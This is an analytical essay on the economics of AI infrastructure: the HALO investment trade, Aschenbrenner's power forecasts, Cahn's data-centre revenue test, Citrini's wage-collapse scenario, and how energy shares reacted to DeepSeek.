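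Shares in asset-heavy companies could have risen for reasons unrelated to AI. The Iran war raised energy prices, and one fund manager quoted in Morningstar's *Can UK Stocks Still Outperform as Investors Look Beyond AI Tech?* (2026) said peace would probably bring oil and gas shares back down. Zuo and He also cite rising prices for resources and infrastructure in *Halo trade reshapes Wall Street portfolios*. Goldman Sachs itself lists higher real interest rates, political tension between countries and the relocation of supply chains. Higher rates do more harm to software companies whose profits lie far in the future than to companies that already earn a lot.

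Later stock returns fit a general retreat from risk about as well as they fit HALO. EconoTimes' *Health Care, Consumer Staples Outpace Tech in Second Half So Far* (2026) reports that energy performed best of 11 industry groups worldwide between July and early November 2026, while technology performed worst, falling more than 11% after a 28.4% gain in the first half. But health care and consumer staples came second and third, and investors don't usually buy drug makers or food companies for their heavy assets.

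The HALO label also covers two bets that would do badly in different circumstances. In *That which cannot be disrupted*, Brown picks live-event companies such as Live Nation and Formula 1 as the purest HALO shares, because people will still want to attend concerts and races. Stephen Byrd of Morgan Stanley prefers GE Vernova, which sells turbines for data centres. If AI spending stopped, Live Nation might be barely affected, but GE Vernova would lose orders. *HALO Stocks to Dominate 2027 as AI Spending Heads for $1.2tn* (2026) reports that by November, James Green of the financial adviser deVere was predicting that HALO shares would lead the market in 2027, partly because AI spending was heading for $1.2 trillion. An investor who bought HALO shares as protection from AI might therefore be betting heavily on continued AI spending.

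The HALO trade is consistent as a forecast if AI takes over office work but robots remain poor at physical work. Software companies would then face cheap competitors, while railways and mines would pay less for accounting and design. Physical work would be the bottleneck, which would favour companies that already own the equipment.

The trade is much weaker if capable robots follow within a few years. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected "rising values for assets that cannot be 'replicated' by AI". A chatbot can't build a railway, but AI that controls robots might build one cheaply. Among Brown's examples, the rail company CSX would keep some protection, because a competitor would still need a route through towns and permission to use it. Deere would have less, because a competitor with robots could build another tractor factory on any suitable site.

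Share prices depend heavily on earnings more than ten years away. Suppose a company earns $1 a share every year forever and investors discount its earnings at 5%. The share is worth $20, of which the first ten years contribute $7.72. The remaining $12.28, or 61%, comes from 2037 onwards, when many forecasters expect robots to be far better than they are now.

Heavy assets don't guarantee low obsolescence, even without robots. Brown calls the chip maker Intel "incredibly HALO" because its factories are in the United States. But after Intel announced $20 billion of new factories in 2021, its shares lost about 70% over the next few years. A chip factory costs as much as several power stations, and a competitor with a better manufacturing process can make it obsolete long before it wears out.

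### Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2030

Aschenbrenner expected the computing used to train the largest AI models to roughly triple each year, and total investment in AI to double each year. By around 2030, one training cluster would draw 100 gigawatts (GW), more than 20% of US electricity production, and all AI computing would use as much electricity as the United States now produces. The table compares his forecasts for about 2026 with the closest available figures.

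| | Forecast for about 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | 1 million H100 equivalents, 1 GW | SpaceXAI's fleet is nearing 1.44 million chips, and it is building a 1.2 GW power plant |
| Yearly investment in AI | $500 billion | Leading cloud companies plan $715 billion of capital spending, not all for AI |
| Electricity for AI | About 210 TWh | About 155 TWh in 2025, or 230 TWh in 2026 if growth stays at 50% |
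| Best AI revenue at one large technology company | $100 billion a year by the middle of the year | About $60 billion in March |

The revenue figure comes from *How did Leopold do* (2026), which calls it Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. Claude did most of the checking for that review. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which AI also helped to write, judges three of his main predictions on track and four undecided. It judges one wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fall far behind. His prediction of human-level AI by 2027 is not yet due.

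Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2026 have held up well, but those for 2030 require much faster growth. AI's electricity use would have to rise from about 230 TWh in 2026 to 4,250 TWh in 2030, doubling every year. If it grew by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach less than 1,200 TWh. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use only 465 TWh in 2030, a ninth of Aschenbrenner's figure. His single 100 GW cluster would use 876 TWh if it ran at full power all year, almost as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use.

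Aschenbrenner was right that power would become a serious constraint. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits him with emphasising power over chips about six months before industry forecasts did. Aschenbrenner also named high-bandwidth memory as a likely shortage. He proposed using natural gas to supply the power. For a 100 GW cluster, he estimated that this would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year, and roughly $100 billion of power plants, which would take about two years to build.

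The drilling estimate still looks reasonable, but the two-year estimate does not. Customers who order large turbines now must wait until 2030 or 2031 for delivery. Supplying 4,250 TWh in a year takes an average of 485 GW, which is more than seven years of output from all the world's gas turbine factories. Solar panels and batteries could provide some of it, and Aschenbrenner also wanted governments to relax their restrictions on building. Even so, it is hard to see how manufacturers could supply enough equipment for AI to use that much power by 2030 if people do all the construction.

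Aschenbrenner's two best-known predictions, about human-level AI and electricity demand, are largely independent. He thought that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for human-level AI, and that companies would use the trillion-dollar, 100 GW cluster for superintelligence. Human-level AI could therefore arrive on time even if the electricity forecast fails. The 100 GW figure is his forecast of what companies would choose to build in a race for more computing. If energy efficiency improved unexpectedly, he expected them to use the same power to do more computing, which in effect assumes that rebound cancels the whole saving. Anthropic has stayed at the frontier with fairly small training runs, but it has kept buying more computing.

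### Cahn's test of data-centre spending

When Cahn wrote, AI companies were discussing 100 or even 250 GW of new data centres, while ChatGPT was bringing in about $12 billion a year and Anthropic about $5 billion. He thought "nothing short of AGI" could justify such plans, and that many leading researchers now expected AGI later than they had before. He also rejected stockpiling computing power for later, because chips lose value quickly.

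A rough calculation gives the revenue the plans would need. It assumes a cost of $45 billion per gigawatt, the middle of the IEA's range for advanced AI data centres, with four-fifths of this paying for equipment that lasts five years and the rest for assets that last 25. It also assumes that electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The last two rows compare the result with the extra GDP that the IEA expects from AI in 2035, which is 1.3% to 3.8%, assuming a world economy of $110 trillion.

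| | 100 GW | 250 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $4.5 trillion | $11.3 trillion |
| Revenue needed each year | $0.84 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Share of extra GDP, low estimate | 59% | 147% |
| Share of extra GDP, high estimate | 20% | 50% |

The calculation leaves out interest, staff and profit, so the true requirement is higher. Even so, 100 GW could pay for itself without human-level AI if AI companies captured somewhat more than a fifth of the gains in the IEA's high estimate. For 250 GW they would need well over half, which few suppliers of a general-purpose technology have managed. Cahn's argument is therefore persuasive for the largest plans but weaker for smaller ones. It is stronger still for SpaceX's goal of launching 100 GW every year.

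A reader who replied to Cahn was more optimistic, assuming that AI agents would save 1% of the world's $55 trillion wage bill and raise productivity by 3%. Together these gains come to about $3.9 trillion a year, which would be several times the cost of 100 GW. But that figure is the benefit to everyone who uses AI, and competition between AI companies could leave most of it with their customers.

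Cahn's critics have better evidence from 2026 revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes, an annual rate of $44 billion and almost nine times the rate Cahn cited. AI systems have also found proofs of famous conjectures since he wrote, which counts against his impression that progress was slowing. But it would still take about 19 companies with Anthropic's revenue to pay for 100 GW. Investors also worry about circular financing, in which suppliers put money into AI companies that then spend it on the suppliers' products. Investors can learn little from such sales about what ordinary customers will pay.

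Cahn's argument leaves out the physical scale of AI. Even if AGI is necessary to justify the data centres, it may not be sufficient, because it would also have to create an enormous amount of profitable work. If each AI worker used 1,400 watts, 100 GW could run 71 million of them, and each would have to earn only $1.35 an hour to cover the cost. If each used 20 watts, the same power could run 5 billion, and each would have to earn about 2 cents an hour. But if customers wanted only 71 million of these 20-watt workers, 1.4 GW would be enough and the rest of the capacity would stand idle.

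### Citrini's collapse in wages and spending

Citrini Research presented its essay as a financial report from June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced a large share of office workers, those workers have cut their spending, and the economy is in crisis. The preface, quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction". The summary by helioscapitalpartner, in *Citrini Research*, adds that an oversupply of AI and infrastructure pushes down the price of intelligence, and wages with it.

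The hardware for Citrini's scenario could exist by 2028. If AI replaced 20 million US office workers, about one US job in eight, 4.6 million AI workers running around the clock could match their hours. With one H100 each, they would draw 6.4 GW and need less than three times the computing power that OpenAI has already disclosed. Oversupply is also consistent with the scenario, because the IEA expects 120 GW of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade and these AI workers would use only about 5% of it. Of the four scenarios, Citrini's comes closest to assuming AI with a small physical scale and little rebound.

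AI's effect on factories and power stations depends on what the owners of AI do with their profits. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. Households consume 70 units, companies invest 15 and the government buys 15. If AI cuts wages by 10%, workers lose 6 units and owners gain 6. If workers then spend 6 units less and owners consume only 40% of their gain (2.4 units), total consumption falls by 3.6 units, or about 5%.

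The owners could invest those 3.6 units in data centres, robots and power stations. Investment would then rise by 24% and total output would stay the same, with fewer restaurant meals and more transformers. But if companies saw no customers for additional output, they might not make this extra investment. Output would then fall to 96.4 units, even before the unemployed cut their spending again. Companies would have 3.6% more capacity than they needed, and since only about 3.3% of long-lived equipment wears out each year, they could stop ordering it for a year. The same fall in wages could therefore produce either a boom or a collapse in orders for heavy assets.

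*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, accused Citrini of ignoring basic macroeconomics. Economists usually respond to such stories by arguing that cheaper production raises someone's income, and that governments and central banks can support spending when it falls. British history offers some support for this. Between about 1800 and 1840, output per worker rose by more than a third while real wages stagnated, a period that economic historians call Engels' pause. Coal production still more than doubled, because factory owners kept reinvesting their profits. But those changes took forty years, and governments may respond too slowly to a change that takes only two years.

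Citrini's scenario also conflicts with part of the HALO trade, although both start with AI replacing office work. Households that live on wages buy much of what FedEx, Verizon and Live Nation sell. An investor who finds Citrini's scenario convincing can't assume that these companies will be protected by their physical assets.

### Share prices after DeepSeek

On January 27, 2025, investors reacted to DeepSeek's cheap new model by selling shares in companies that supply chips, electricity and power equipment for AI. Nvidia fell 17% and lost nearly $600 billion of market value. Among power companies, Vistra fell about 28% and Constellation Energy about 21%. The equipment makers GE Vernova and Siemens Energy fell about 21% and 20%.

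Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by about 50% that year, and gas turbine orders rose by 70%. GE Vernova's shares more than tripled in the twelve months to April 2026, according to Sherwood News. Selling and staying out was a costly mistake, but the growth in demand doesn't prove that cheaper AI raises electricity use. AI customers also started using energy-intensive agents, and turbine makers had many customers outside AI. Electricity use might have risen even faster without DeepSeek.

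Some energy companies depend much more on AI than others. Spencer and Singh studied this for the IEA by comparing share prices before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between December 2022 and January 2026, the market value of US utilities rose by about 38% in the main data-centre regions and by 17% elsewhere. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose by more than 70%. Makers of large gas turbines and grid equipment, US nuclear companies and some fuel-cell and geothermal firms did much better, and a few of these groups outpaced AI companies.

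A rising share price could have many causes, so Spencer and Singh also measured how closely energy shares followed AI shares from day to day. In an invented example, a 1% rise in AI shares goes with a 0.2% rise in a turbine maker's shares before ChatGPT's release and a 0.9% rise afterwards, so the link strengthens by 0.7 percentage points. They calculated this change for each part of the energy industry, allowing for other market movements and major changes in US energy law. The link strengthened most for US nuclear companies and for makers of large turbines and grid equipment. For most other groups, including utilities, they found no statistically significant change.

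They attribute the lack of a general effect to the small size of data centres' demand. Powering data centres will take $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion of investment by 2030, compared with about $18 trillion for the whole energy sector. Regulation may also weaken the link between AI news and utilities' share prices. In 24 US states, regulators or utilities have approved or proposed rules that make data centres share the risk, such as minimum payments for up to 20 years or fees for closing early. These rules protect a utility if AI disappoints, and regulated prices limit its earnings if AI booms. Its share price might therefore barely move even if investors expected a great deal of new demand.

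The study doesn't show whether HALO shares are a good purchase, because its data end just before Brown named the trade. It also covers a period in which AI was mostly an assistant. If robots started to build factories, demand could spread to copper mines, steelworks and ordinary utilities, whose shares had little connection with AI before 2026.

### Why a price does not reveal a forecast

A share price reflects how likely investors think each outcome is and what they think the company would be worth in it. Very different beliefs can therefore produce the same price, as in this example of a turbine maker whose shares trade at $100.

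| Belief | Chance of a boom | Value in a boom | Value otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderate boom is fairly likely | 40% | $160 | $60 |
| An enormous boom is unlikely | 10% | $460 | $60 |
| AI will make no difference | 0% | not applicable | $100 |

If the price fell to $79, the same percentage drop as GE Vernova's shares had after DeepSeek, investors with the first belief might have cut the chance of a boom from 40% to 19%. They might instead have kept the chance at 40% and decided that a boom would be worth only about $108. Someone who saw only the price couldn't tell which had happened. Interest rates can also move the price, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

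In November 2026, HSBC strategist Alastair Pinder pointed out that Walmart was trading at 40 times its expected earnings and Nvidia at only 13, EconoTimes reports. Investors may have thought that AI spending would soon fall, but the same prices would also make sense to someone who, like Aschenbrenner, expected computing to keep growing while competitors took Nvidia's customers. Pinder thought the move into safer shares had gone too far.

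Share prices can also respond to scenarios that are not forecasts. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed part of a market fall in February to Citrini's essay, which its writers had labelled as a hypothetical. Prices also affect the future they are supposed to predict, because a company with expensive shares can raise money more cheaply. Spencer and Singh describe how "neo-clouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing, more than doubled in value between March and October 2025 and then lost almost all of the gain. While their share prices were high, these companies could finance data centres that they might not have built otherwise.

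Comparing the prices of several assets can still rule out some forecasts that investors might hold. Bond yields, for example, are too low for investors to be confident of explosive growth. High turbine share prices are therefore more likely to reflect a temporary shortage of turbines, or a small chance of explosive growth.
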